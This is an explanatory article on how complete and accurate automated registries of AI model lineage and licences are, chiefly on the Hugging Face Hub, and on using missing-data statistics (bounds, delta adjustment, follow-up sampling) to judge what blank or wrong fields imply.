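# Reliability of automated registries of AI model lineage and documentation

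## What an automated registry of AI models records and how entries get there

An automated registry is a catalog of AI models in which software gathers, fills in or scores the entries. An entry may list a model's maker, licence, training data and known limits, as well as the older model it was built from. Buyers can check the registry before deploying a model, researchers can use it to study how models spread, and regulators could use it to monitor models that are far too numerous to inspect one by one. Many entries have gaps, and a reader cannot tell from an empty field alone whether the maker disclosed nothing or the software missed the disclosure. The reader also cannot tell whether models with empty fields resemble the rest.

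Much of the research on these gaps concerns the Hugging Face Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face, where people publish models and datasets. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, counted 2,942,466 public models there. Each model has its own repository, a folder with a version history. It usually holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), a configuration file that describes the architecture, and a README file.

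### The model card and its fields

The README serves as the model card. In its *Model Cards* documentation, Hugging Face asks owners to describe the model there, including its intended uses, limitations, training, datasets and test results. Above this description is a block of metadata that software can read, with fields such as `license`, `datasets`, `language` and `base_model`. Owners can type the values themselves or use a form on the website, and many software libraries fill in some of them automatically at upload.

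The `base_model` field names the parent model. The Hub distinguishes four ways of making a child from a parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) defines them roughly as follows. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data, which changes its weights. An adapter comes from a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute, in which the developer trains a small set of parameters and leaves most of the parent's weights unchanged. Quantization lowers the numerical precision of the weights, for example from 16 bits to 4, so that the model needs less memory. Merging combines the weights of several parents, often by averaging. The paper also lists distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and pruning, which removes parts of a network, but the Hub has no separate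 label for either.

If the owner doesn't set the relationship, the Hub infers it, and the inference can be wrong. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4* (rakuten-junliu) describes a quantization of a model from the Japanese company Rakuten, but the Hub's family tree labels it "Finetuned". A correct entry can also lack detail. *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR* (TylorShine) describes a merge made by adding Rakuten's model to DeepSeek-R1-0528 and subtracting DeepSeek-V3-0324. The `base_model` list includes all three models but has no way to show that DeepSeek-V3-0324 was subtracted.

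Software can draw a family tree by following these links from child to parent. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) did this for a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree consists of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and its 146 derivatives, many of them from outside developers. Granite has eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations. Sixteen have no recorded children. The remaining 128 models descend from the other two, both fine-tunes, and the tree spans five generations.

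The family tree includes a relationship only if someone recorded it on the Hub. If the maker of a derivative model leaves the field empty, the model appears to have been trained from scratch. The definition of a family also separates some related models. Laufer and colleagues treat the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 as separate families because each appears on the Hub as its own base model.

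### Bills of materials, generators and bots

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, puts similar information into a standard machine-readable format. The idea came to software from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts of a product. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX, a leading standard for software inventories, to cover models and datasets. The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept 36. It made only five fields mandatory for models and six for datasets, choosing those most likely to exist in real projects, so a record can meet the standard with most of its fields blank. CycloneDX, a rival standard, also has AI fields.

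A model card mainly describes how a model behaves and what it is for, whereas an AIBOM lists what went into the model. The AIBOM often depends on the model card. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes slow adoption partly to the manual effort of keeping such records up to date, and software now does much of that work.

Crawlers copy what a hub already exposes. Laufer and colleagues paged through the Hub's lists of models, each with at most 1,000 entries, and then fetched the model cards one at a time. Generators turn such material into a new record. The generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, takes a model's name, reads its metadata, card, licence and configuration, and writes a CycloneDX file. It also scores each record out of 100 for completeness. Other generators work closer to training. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) presents one that runs on top of MLflow, a system for managing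 machine-learning projects, and combines fixed rules with language models.

Some bots propose edits to the model cards themselves. Hugging Face describes its Librarian Bots as an effort to use machine learning to improve metadata and documentation on the Hub, "one PR at a time". A PR, or pull request, is a proposed edit that the repository's owner can accept or refuse. In one such request, Librarian Bot suggested a German language model as the parent after a text-pattern search of the README. In another, it took the parent's name from an adapter's configuration file. For a merged model, it found the parents in the merging tool's settings file. That edit never reached the model card, because it conflicted with other changes to the README and the owner closed the request.

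Hugging Face's staff make similar proposals by hand. In *Add base_model metadata*, an employee, davanstrien, supplied a model's missing parent. In *Add model card and metadata*, another employee, nielsr, wrote an entire card for an image-sharpening model. Both owners accepted the changes. A filled field is weaker evidence of a maker's openness than it looks, because someone else may have filled it.

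### Six steps from the maker to the registry

A registry shows a model's parent correctly only if the developer knows the parent, discloses it and puts the disclosure where the registry's software checks. The software must then extract the name correctly and link it to the right model and version. Someone must also keep the entry current, and a different error can arise at each of these steps.

Makers do not always know the full ancestry of the models they release. Ajibode and colleagues note that a model may be the result of several undocumented rounds of reuse. A developer who starts from such a model can name that model but not its ancestors. Hugging Face's *Base Model Metadata Sprint*, a drive in which volunteers added missing parents, warned that some models may have no clear base model. Its instructions put accuracy first and told volunteers to mark a model "Not Required" rather than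 add a wrong parent. This helps avoid false entries, but the same mark then covers both models that have no parent and models whose parent a volunteer could not establish.

In March 2026, Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without disclosing that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer intercepted traffic from Cursor's product and found the name Kimi in the model's identifier. Cursor then confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), and a co-founder acknowledged that the omission was a mistake. A registry that reads only published metadata could not have found this parent model, because Cursor had not published it.

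Most blank parent fields come with no such admission. In the card for RakutenAI-3.0, Rakuten (2026) credits "the best from the open-source community" but names no parent, and its press release of March 17, 2026 does the same. The card for the quantized copy lists the architecture as DeepSeek-V3, and TylorShine's formula treats DeepSeek-V3-0324 as the base. These are clues, but neither proves descent, since a developer can train new weights using a published architecture.

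**Misplacement.** Sometimes the maker discloses the parent, but not where software looks for it. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) assembled 22 parent-child pairs to test a method of identifying parents. The public evidence was structured for 15 of them, for example as a `base_model` entry. Six rested on an official statement in ordinary prose and one on weaker documentation, so a program that read only structured fields would have missed seven of the 22. These 22 pairs are too few to show much about the Hub as a whole. Hugging Face is familiar with the problem, though. One of its staff, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, asked a model's owner to put the parent in the `base_model` field so that the website would display it, and the owner agreed to do so from then on.

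Reading the free text as well would recover some of these cases but could also produce false matches. Ajibode and colleagues excluded free text from their search for parent models because many cards mention unrelated models for comparison, and a program can easily mistake one of those for the parent.

Extraction errors also occur with structured fields. Ajibode and colleagues looked for parents in a configuration field, `_name_or_path`, which often holds a file path on the uploader's computer. For a quantized copy of the model bloomz-560m, it held `/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x`. A program that reads only this field gets the name of a temporary folder, even though a person could guess the parent from the copy's title. The researchers found some entry for 93.46% of 317,133 language models, or about 296,000. After they discarded entries that did not lead to a model in their collection, 150,951 parent-child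 pairs remained, so counting filled fields would have overstated the usable lineage by nearly a factor of two.

Generators that use language models can have the opposite problem. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found that its tool tended to fill in missing details with plausible statements that nobody could verify. This is arguably worse than leaving a blank, because a blank at least shows readers that information is missing.

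A registry may copy a parent's name correctly and still link to the wrong model or version. Librarian Bot proposed "bert-base-cased" as one model's parent, but that name lacks the owner's prefix that normally identifies a repository, so other software has to work out which repository it means. Copied documentation can also mislead a registry. One quantized version of Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct reproduces the original README, which describes a model fine-tuned from Granite-3.1-8B-Base. A program that searched for the phrase "finetuned from" would record the grandparent as the parent. The volunteer drive's rule was to prefer the most direct ancestor, but a text search does not identify which ancestor that is. The `base_model` field also takes only the name of a repository, whose contents can change after somebody has built on them.

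Registry information can become outdated. Hugging Face's page about its Librarian Bots still gives the Hub's size as "over 200,000 models", less than a tenth of the recent count. The Hub has a `new_version` field that links an old model to its successor, but the owner has to fill it in. Platform changes can also alter records when the models themselves haven't changed. The Hub used to list a model under the Transformers library by default if it had a configuration file and no other clue to its library. For repositories created after August 2024, the owner must name the library, so differences in the library field between the two periods would partly reflect this rule change.

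### Four uses and the accuracy each needs

An overseer could use a registry to trace a flaw from one model to its descendants. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map of models for this and other uses, so that people can apply what they know about a model's bias or training data to its descendants. Tracing needs high sensitivity, meaning the software must find nearly all the links that exist. False links do less harm than missed ones because an investigator can test a suspected descendant and clear it.

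Even a low rate of missed links makes a long lineage hard to recover in full. If software records each true link with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of recovering a four-link path in full is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Laufer and colleagues found lineages nearly 40 generations deep, for which the chance is below 0.02. The effect of a missed link also depends on its position. In the Granite tree, two of the root's eighteen children have offspring. Losing the links to those two would cut off 128 further models from the root, while losing the links to the other sixteen would cut off only those sixteen.

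A mostly empty registry can still give a good estimate of how common a practice is, provided the recorded models resemble the unrecorded ones. Suppose a fifth of all models are quantizations. If the registry captures 40% of quantizations and 40% of everything else, the recorded share is still a fifth. If it captures 80% of quantizations and 40% of the rest, the recorded share rises to a third. Unequal capture is plausible on the Hub because some tools write metadata automatically and others leave it to the owner. Among models with declared parents, Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common in language models than in vision models. A gap that wide could remain even if recording were quite unequal, but a 20% difference might disappear.

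To compare developers, an overseer needs the registry's software to work equally well on each of them. For example, two companies might each disclose the parents of 90 out of 100 models, but one always uses the `base_model` field and the other puts half of its disclosures in prose. A registry that reads only the field would credit them with 90 and 45, and a ranking based on those numbers would place the second company lower only because of how it formats its disclosures.

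The most demanding use of a registry is to show that one developer broke a duty to disclose. Even a low average error rate does not settle an individual case. Suppose 1,000 models have parents, the makers of 900 disclosed them, and the software finds 90% of those disclosures and never invents one. The registry would leave the parent field blank for 190 models, and the makers of 90 of those (47%) did disclose. A blank is therefore a reason to look further. Before alleging a breach, the overseer would have to search by hand wherever the duty allows disclosure, and confirm that the model has a parent and that the duty applied at the time. If the rule depends on knowledge, the overseer would also have to establish what the maker knew.

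## What missing-data theory says about gaps in a registry

An overseer can infer little about one developer from a blank field, but may still hope to use thousands of entries to estimate, for example, how often a model's licence conflicts with its parent's. Whether the filled-in entries can support such an estimate depends on why the others are empty. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly in surveys where people skip questions and in medical trials where patients drop out.

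Sometimes a registry lacks a fact because it has no entry for the model. If a company offers a model only through its own product, a catalog built by crawling the Hub will have no row for it. Missing models don't lower the coverage figure, because they leave no blank fields to count, and only an outside list can show how many there are. Researchers sometimes create this gap on purpose. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) began with 1,922,385 models on the Hub and kept the 148,729 that had at least one "like", plus their ancestors. Their results therefore leave out models with no likes, except those that are ancestors of a liked model.

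An empty field is easier to study than a wrong value. The registry usually records other things about the model, such as its library and upload date, and an analyst can use these to compare models with and without blanks. A blank parent field can be correct, since a model trained from scratch has no parent. A wrong value is harder to notice because the field is filled in. The Hub labels the quantized Rakuten model "Finetuned", for example, and methods for missing data would treat that label as a true observation.

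### Three kinds of missingness

Suppose an analyst wants to know Y, which is 1 if a model's licence conflicts with its parent's and 0 if it doesn't. Let R be 1 if the registry names a parent, so that the analyst can check for a conflict, and 0 if the parent field is blank. X stands for everything the registry records for every model.

The parent field is missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance of a blank is the same for every model, whatever its X and Y. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that runs out of batteries. The registry equivalent would be a network fault that wipes a random batch of records during a crawl. The surviving entries would then be a random sample of the whole. Real faults are seldom this random. For example, a crawler that reads the Hub's list from most to least downloaded and crashes near the end loses the least popular models.

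The field is missing at random if the chance of a blank depends only on X, so that P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Despite the name, the gaps can follow a strong pattern, as long as the registry records whatever drives it. For example, a registry might hold 500 models from a library that writes the parent automatically and 500 from a library that leaves this to the owner. The automatic library has parents on record for 90% of its models and a conflict rate of 20%, while the manual one has 30% on record and a conflict rate of 50%. Of the 600 filled-in entries, 165 (27.5%) show a conflict, but the true rate across all 1,000 models is 35%. An analyst can recover the true rate by computing the rate within each library and weighting it by that library's share of all models, because within a library, models with blank entries have the same conflict rate as the others.

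The field is missing not at random if the chance of a blank depends on Y itself, even among models with the same X. An owner might leave out the parent model because the parent's licence forbids what the owner is doing with the derivative. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* (Leacy, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) describes a medical case with the same structure. In a survey of 34,446 adults in Zambia, 31.8% had no HIV test result, and people who believed they were infected had a reason to refuse the test. Among men who reported an earlier positive result, 41.8% refused, compared with 29.2% of those who reported a negative one.

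The Zambian survey asked everyone about earlier tests, so the analysts could use the answers to account for some of the refusals. A registry could similarly record more about each model, such as the architecture listed in its configuration file, which might help to separate likely derivatives from models trained from scratch. X would then account for some of the missingness that otherwise depends on Y, though nobody can be sure that it would account for all of it.

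The classification goes back to *Inference and Missing Data*, in which Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that produced the gaps. The terms have since changed. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that Rubin's paper did not mention "missing completely at random" and used "observed at random" instead. They also distinguish a narrow reading of "missing at random", which concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, from a broad reading, which concerns every pattern that could have occurred. An analyst who wants a method to work on each new snapshot of a registry needs the broad reading, because the gaps will be in different places each time.

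Blanks come from both owners, who may conceal parent models selectively, and software, which may miss disclosures only because of where they appear in the model card. If the registry recorded each card's format, the values the software missed could be missing at random even though those the owners withheld were not.

### Why registry data alone cannot settle which kind it is

An analyst can sometimes disprove "missing completely at random" with the registry's own data. If coverage differs between libraries by more than chance would explain, the assumption is false. No such test separates missing at random from missing not at random. For example, two hubs could have identical filled-in entries, 35% of which show a conflict. Among the models with blank fields, 35% could have a conflict on one hub and 59% on the other. The two registries would look the same because the hubs differ only in the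 unrecorded values.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that, for any fitted model in which the gaps depend on the missing values, there is another that assumes the values are missing at random and fits the recorded data exactly as well. The counterpart replaces the original model's distribution for the missing values, given the recorded ones, with the distribution that would hold if the values were missing at random. The fit stays the same because this changes only what the model implies about values that nobody has seen. A good fit is therefore no evidence for either assumption, unless the analyst already has strong reasons to believe one particular model.

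Molenberghs and colleagues use a survey from the month before Slovenia voted on independence from Yugoslavia to estimate the share of people who would turn out and vote yes. Many respondents answered "don't know". Two estimates that assumed these answers were missing at random gave 89.2% and 88.3%, while one that assumed they were missing not at random gave 78.2%. The actual figure was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues count this in favour of starting from missing at random. But it is only one case, and only the vote showed which estimates were close. Undecided voters also have less reason to hide an answer than a model owner who has breached the parent model's licence.

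### How far the observed average can stray

The error in the observed rate follows from the definition of covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise together:

Cov(R, Y) = E(RY) − E(R) × E(Y)

Here E means the average over all models. The product RY equals Y for filled-in entries and 0 for blanks, so E(RY) is P(R = 1) × E(Y | R = 1). E(R) is simply P(R = 1), the coverage. Substituting both and dividing by the coverage gives

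E(Y | R = 1) − E(Y) = Cov(R, Y) / P(R = 1)

The left side is the bias, which is the mean among filled-in entries minus the true mean. It is zero if owners with a conflict are as likely to have the field filled in as owners without one. For a given covariance, the bias grows as coverage falls.

The bias also equals the share of blanks multiplied by the difference between the average among filled-in entries and the average among blanks, a form that is often easier to use. It follows from splitting the true average into recorded and unrecorded parts, as Manski (2022) does at the start of *Inference with Imputed Data*. Jewitt and colleagues found that 29.6% of Hub models declare a parent, so 70.4% do not. At that coverage, if conflicts are ten percentage points more common among models with blanks, the observed rate is about seven points too low.

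The formula does not include the number of models. On a hub of 1.9 million models, 29.6% coverage gives about 569,000 filled-in entries. If 35% of them showed a conflict, the usual 95% margin of error would be about a tenth of a percentage point. That margin covers only random sampling error, so anyone who treated it as the total uncertainty would be badly misled.

Even the direction of the bias can be hard to predict. Jewitt and colleagues could trace rights notices from dataset to model to application only where the metadata named the dataset. They note that owners who name their datasets may also document their work better in general. They call the direction of the bias ambiguous and decline to generalize their end-to-end results to the rest of the Hub.

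### Worst-case bounds and delta adjustment

An analyst who can't defend an assumption about the blanks can still work out the range of possible answers. Suppose coverage is 29.6% and 35% of filled-in entries (an invented figure) have a licence conflict. A model without a parent counts as having no conflict, so Y has a value for every model.

*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the bounds for any such rate. If none of the models with blanks has a conflict, the overall rate is 0.296 × 0.35, or about 10%. If all of them do, it is that figure plus 0.704, or about 81%. For a yes-or-no value, the width of the range equals the share of blanks, so collecting more entries at the same coverage would not narrow it. In a simulation in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, 2017), making the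 experiment 100 times larger shrank the ordinary confidence interval but not the range due to missing outcomes.

Delta adjustment explores the ground between these extremes. Leacy and colleagues first predict the missing values as if they were missing at random, then shift the log-odds of the prediction by a chosen number, δ. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In the simplest case, with no other information about the models,

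logit P(Y = 1 | R = 0) = logit P(Y = 1 | R = 1) + δ

For the invented conflict rate of 35%, the odds are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. With δ = +1, the analyst multiplies these odds by e, about 2.72, to get 1.46, which is a conflict rate of 59% among blanks. The overall estimate is then 0.296 × 0.35 + 0.704 × 0.59, or 52%.

| Assumption about models with blank fields | Conflict rate among them | Estimate for all models |
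|---|---|---|
| None has a conflict | 0% | 10% |
| δ = −1 | 17% | 22% |
| δ = 0 (same rate as filled-in entries) | 35% | 35% |
| δ = +1 | 59% | 52% |
| All have a conflict | 100% | 81% |

The analyst has to choose δ using information from outside the incomplete data. *Evaluation of a weighting approach for performing sensitivity analysis after multiple imputation* (Hayati Rezvan, White and colleagues, 2015) tested a graphical method for choosing a closely related parameter from the incomplete data itself. In simulated examples with a known true value, the range suggested by the method did not include that value. Leacy and colleagues instead combined expert opinion with a study in Malawi that had followed people through three yearly rounds of HIV testing. In their main scenarios, the odds of infection among people without a test result ranged from one to five times the odds among people with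 a result.

Models trained from scratch lower δ for licence conflicts, because they have blank parent fields and cannot conflict with a parent. Owners who hide a parent to avoid its licence raise it. In the example, the estimate passes 50% when δ reaches about 0.87, where the odds of a conflict are 2.4 times as high among models with a blank parent field as among the rest. Only a reader who finds that ratio implausible can rule out that most models have a conflict.

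Comparisons between groups need particular care when data are missing. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Leurent, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed a British weight-loss trial in which only 31% of the 537 participants had complete data on costs and quality of life. Under the assumption that data were missing at random, the programme had a 48% chance of being cost-effective. Lowering the missing quality-of-life scores by 10% in both arms of the trial reduced this chance to 41%. When the reduction differed between the arms by five percentage points, the chance ranged from 16% to 75%. For a ranking of AI developers, differences between companies in how many problems their blanks hide may therefore matter more than whether blanks hide problems in general.

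Bounds of 10% to 81% can seem too wide to act on. Coppock and colleagues concede that worst-case bounds tend to be wide and uninformative when much of the data is missing. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but make them less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". A single figure can look precise only because the assumption behind it is hidden. For 2001, the US Census Bureau's method of filling in missing incomes gave a family poverty rate of 14.6%, while Manski's bounds ran from 11.0% to 31.5%. For 2011, the Bureau's estimate was 17.6%, and the bounds were 13.9% to 33.9%. The point estimates show poverty rising, but the bounds overlap too much for the data alone to confirm it.

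Some decisions can be made even when the bounds are wide. An overseer who would open an inquiry if more than 5% of models had a conflict could do so in the example, because the lower bound exceeds 5%. A little more evidence can also narrow the range. If a reliable check showed that at least a quarter of the models with blank parent fields have no parent, the upper bound would fall from 81% to 63%. The objection still applies to any threshold inside the range. In that case it is sensible to collect better evidence about the blanks, since picking a convenient δ would only hide the problem.

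### When the software makes mistakes

The example so far has taken every filled-in entry as correct. To see what errors do, consider the share of models whose owners have disclosed a parent anywhere in the repository, and call it the true rate. The registry shows a parent if the owner disclosed one and the software found it, which accounts for sensitivity × true rate. It also shows a parent if the owner disclosed nothing and the software recorded one anyway, which accounts for (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Together,

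apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Jewitt and colleagues measured sensitivity for a different task, finding licence texts. Their method, which picked out likely files by name instead of scanning whole repositories, had a sensitivity of 93.6% on a test sample. It detected a full licence text for 4.2% of the models labelled with the licences they studied, and correcting for missed texts would raise that only to about 4.5%. Parents may be harder to find. If the software never invented a parent and had the same sensitivity, coverage of 29.6% would mean the owners of 31.6% of models had disclosed one. At a sensitivity of 60%, the figure would be 49%, and it is impossible to tell from coverage alone which is closer to the truth.

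False entries do the most damage when the disclosure being searched for is rare. Suppose that 2% of models come with a particular disclosure and that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The registry will show a rate of 4.7%, and more than half of the disclosures it records will be false. Errors also distort comparisons between two developers, even when the software performs equally well on both. They multiply the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so with values of 80% and 95%, a gap of 20 percentage points appears as 15.

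*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) bounds the true infection rate using assumptions about untested people and test accuracy. Early in the pandemic, many infected people were not tested and some tests missed infections, so reported infection rates were too low and the reported share of infected people who became severely ill was too high. A registry could have a similar distortion. If it misses most descendants of a flawed model but harmful incidents come to light anyway, the share of descendants involved in them will look too high.

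The same approach works for the licence example. Suppose the conflict-checking software correctly flags at least 90% of the entries with a conflict and clears at least 90% of those without one. The true conflict rate among filled-in entries could then be from 28% to 39%, and the bounds for all models would widen from 10–81% to 8–82%. At such low coverage, blank entries cause far more uncertainty than moderate errors in the filled-in ones.

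### Gaps along a chain

Missing declarations compound along a lineage, just as the software's misses do. If owners declare each of three links with probability one half, independently of the others, only one chain in eight is fully visible. The other seven look like complete but shorter chains. Starting from the youngest model in each chain, a program would find no ancestors in half the cases, one in a quarter, two in an eighth and all three in an eighth. On average, it would report a depth of 0.875 links when the true depth is three.

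Independence is a strong assumption, because the same developers may make several models in a chain, and some communities may document everything while others document nothing. If half of all chains had every link declared and the other half had none, each link would still have a 50% chance of being declared, but half of the chains would be fully visible. With the same coverage, every chain could instead have at least one gap, and none would be fully visible. The share of complete chains could therefore be anywhere between zero and one half when 50% of single links are declared.

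Jewitt and colleagues encountered this attrition when they tried to trace AI components from dataset to model to application. Only 7.1% of the 1,922,385 models declared a training dataset. Some declared names lacked the owner's prefix, and the researchers could match 10,193 of the 12,514 distinct names to a real dataset. Their final collection of complete chains contained 6,664 models, about 0.35% of the starting number. Missing metadata explains only part of that drop, because they also excluded models with no likes and required evidence that each model was used by an application with at least one GitHub star.

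### The limits of tests on hidden values

Imputation fills gaps with predictions, for instance by inferring a model's parent from its name or weights. A common way to test such a method is to hide some of the declared parents and count how many it recovers. This measures accuracy only on models whose owners declared a parent, and accuracy may differ on the models that need imputation, whose owners did not.

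Suppose a method recovers 95% of hidden parents at 29.6% coverage. Its accuracy on the other 70.4% of models could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so its accuracy over the whole hub lies between 28% and 99%. Accuracy is probably lower on those other models, partly because an owner who conceals a parent may also have changed the model's name and removed other clues. The test also excludes models trained from scratch, since they have no parent to hide, and a method that always names a parent would be wrong about all of them.

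According to Manski, an average computed from recorded and imputed values together is correct only if the imputed values have the same average as the true missing values. Analysts usually justify this condition by assuming that the values are missing at random given X, which the recorded data cannot test. A held-out test does not check that assumption either, but it is worth running because it can expose a method that fails even on well-documented models.

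Treating predictions as facts can also hide a relationship a researcher wants to study. Manski discusses medical studies in which researchers guessed patients' missing genetic markers from other markers, then compared the guesses with the patients' health. They didn't use health data to make the guesses, so in a large sample the comparison revealed nothing beyond what the known markers already predicted. A researcher studying whether the choice of parent affects safety would have the same problem if the registry had filled in every model's parent from its architecture alone.

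### Following up a random sample of blanks

Evidence from outside the registry can replace the untestable assumption. Coppock and colleagues build on a survey method that Hansen and Hurwitz proposed in 1946. After a cheap first survey, interviewers make an intensive effort to reach a random sample of the people who did not reply. Because the sample is random, its answers can represent those of all the nonrespondents, however much they differ from the people who replied at first.

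Investigators could draw 200 blank registry entries at random, read the full repositories, ask the owners and compare the weights with those of likely parents. Suppose they settled every case and found 100 licence conflicts. The estimate for the whole hub would be 0.296 × 0.35 + 0.704 × 0.50, or 46%, with a margin of error of about five points, instead of a range 71 points wide. If they could settle only 160 cases and found 80 conflicts, allowing for anywhere from none to all of the other 40 to be conflicts would give a range of 39% to 53%, before accounting for sampling error.

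The same sample could show how often the software misses disclosures. If 20 of the 200 repositories named a parent somewhere, about 7% of all models would have a disclosure that the registry lacks. If the existing entries were genuine, the software's sensitivity would be about 81%. Finding false entries would take a second random sample, drawn from the filled-in fields. Researchers have used similar hand searches to check automated trackers of clinical trial results.

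Investigators have to choose the follow-up sample at random from the blank entries. If they started with the models that had the most informative files, they would learn about the easy cases and have to guess about the rest. The follow-up must also measure the same thing as the registry, a condition Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. An owner asked about a missing parent model may add it or change the licence, so investigators should save a copy of the repository before contacting the owner.

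## Counts of declared lineage and licences across Hugging Face

Several research groups have collected the metadata of every public model on the Hugging Face Hub and counted how many fields were filled in. The February 2026 licence audit by Jewitt and colleagues used a snapshot from August 8, 2025, in which 29.6% of models declared a parent and 7.1% declared a training dataset. The Hub has grown by about half since then, so these shares may have changed.

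Horwitz and colleagues' study of a snapshot of about 1.5 million models supports the figure for the share of models that declare a parent, putting it at under 30%. The share that declare a dataset is less certain, since Jewitt and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found about 14%. Either the share halved as the Hub grew or the two teams counted different things.

Licence labels are more common than either. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites work by Stalnaker and colleagues in which 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets declared a machine-readable licence. For a larger count in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,627,519 models. Their table of licence types covers 605,367 of them, or 37.2%, but 81,896 of these are in an "unknown" category. That leaves about 32% of all models with a licence of a recognisable type. Horwitz and colleagues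 report that only 8% of models include licence "details", which presumably means more than a label.

Laufer and colleagues found a model card for 67.04% of their 1.86 million models. This limits the other figures, because a model without a card has nowhere to declare a parent or a dataset. At that rate, the 29.6% of models that declare a parent are about 44% of those that could. A card can also be nearly empty. The median card has 2,073 characters, but the shortest has 11.

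A coverage count treats a parent field as filled even if the model it correctly names no longer exists on the Hub. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models that others named as their source (4.8%) no longer existed there. The deletion of one repository, which held the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, left 3,038 broken references.

### From 1.9 million models to 6,664

Few models have records for the whole path that Jewitt and colleagues traced, from dataset to model to application.

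| Models remaining after each step | Number | Share of the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| All public models | 1,922,385 | 100% |
| At least one like | 148,729 | 7.7% |
| The same, plus their declared ancestors | 152,246 | 7.9% |
| The model or an ancestor names a dataset | 39,942 | 2.1% |
| Part of a complete chain | 6,664 | 0.35% |
| Part of a chain with permissive licences throughout | 4,077 | 0.21% |

The largest cut, requiring at least one like, removes 92% of the Hub regardless of documentation. The liked models do seem better documented, since 26% of them and their ancestors have a named dataset, compared with 7.1% of all models. Some of that difference comes from the counting rule, however, because a model is counted if any of its ancestors has a named dataset, even if its own field is blank.

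To find applications, the researchers searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for model names. They kept the 167,959 projects whose Python code loads the named model, then dropped those without a star, GitHub's equivalent of a like. The audit therefore describes fairly well-known models with unusually complete records, used in projects with at least one star.

This selection affects some conclusions more than others. If even these models seldom come with the text of their licence, other models on the Hub probably include it no more often, though the audit did not check. The rate at which copyright notices survive from one link in the chain to the next is harder to generalize, as Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), another study of licences along these chains, is limited in the same way because it covers only models that declare their training data.

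Some percentages also count chains rather than models. The 6,664 models form 124,278 chains, an average of about 19 per model, but popular models have far more. The text model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, is used in 907 applications. Percentages of chains therefore mostly reflect popular models and don't show the percentage of models.

### Licence labels without the licence

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 let people reuse, change and sell a work, but anyone who passes it on must include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues looked for both in 1,015 datasets, 4,077 models and 16,408 applications labelled with permissive licences. They downloaded files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE or README and ran ScanCode, a program that compares files with more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. They counted a licence text as present if at least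 90% of it matched.

The licence text was missing for 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models, but for only 8.1% of the applications. Only 2.3% of datasets and 3.2% of models had both the text and a notice naming a rights holder, compared with 74.2% of applications. The 15 verified organisations with the most followers did no better. Of the 462 datasets and models checked from these organisations, seven had both, and none of Google's 116 included the licence text.

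Search errors cannot explain this gap. The researchers compared their search by file name with a full scan. The search identified at least one of the scan's licences in 97.8% of model repositories but only 85.0% of application repositories, so the true gap may be slightly wider than the reported one.

The more likely cause is the design of the two websites. GitHub projects usually keep a LICENSE file in their main folder, while Hugging Face uses a label in the card's metadata. Even if a registry copies that label perfectly, a buyer can't tell from it whether the licence text is there. Separate fields for the label and the text would fix this.

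Jewitt and colleagues call the practice "permissive washing", which sounds deliberate, but they did not try to measure intent. They argue that reuse without the licence text and notice may fall outside the licence. They also say they are not lawyers, and a court might well accept a clear label as permission. The finding is a reliable count of missing files but a much less reliable count of legal defects.

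The audit then followed copyright notices downstream from the few repositories that had both the licence text and a notice. The 23 qualifying datasets had 58 links to models, and 16 of those models (27.59%) kept the dataset's notice. The 132 qualifying models had 2,104 links to applications, of which 121 (5.75%) kept the model's notice.

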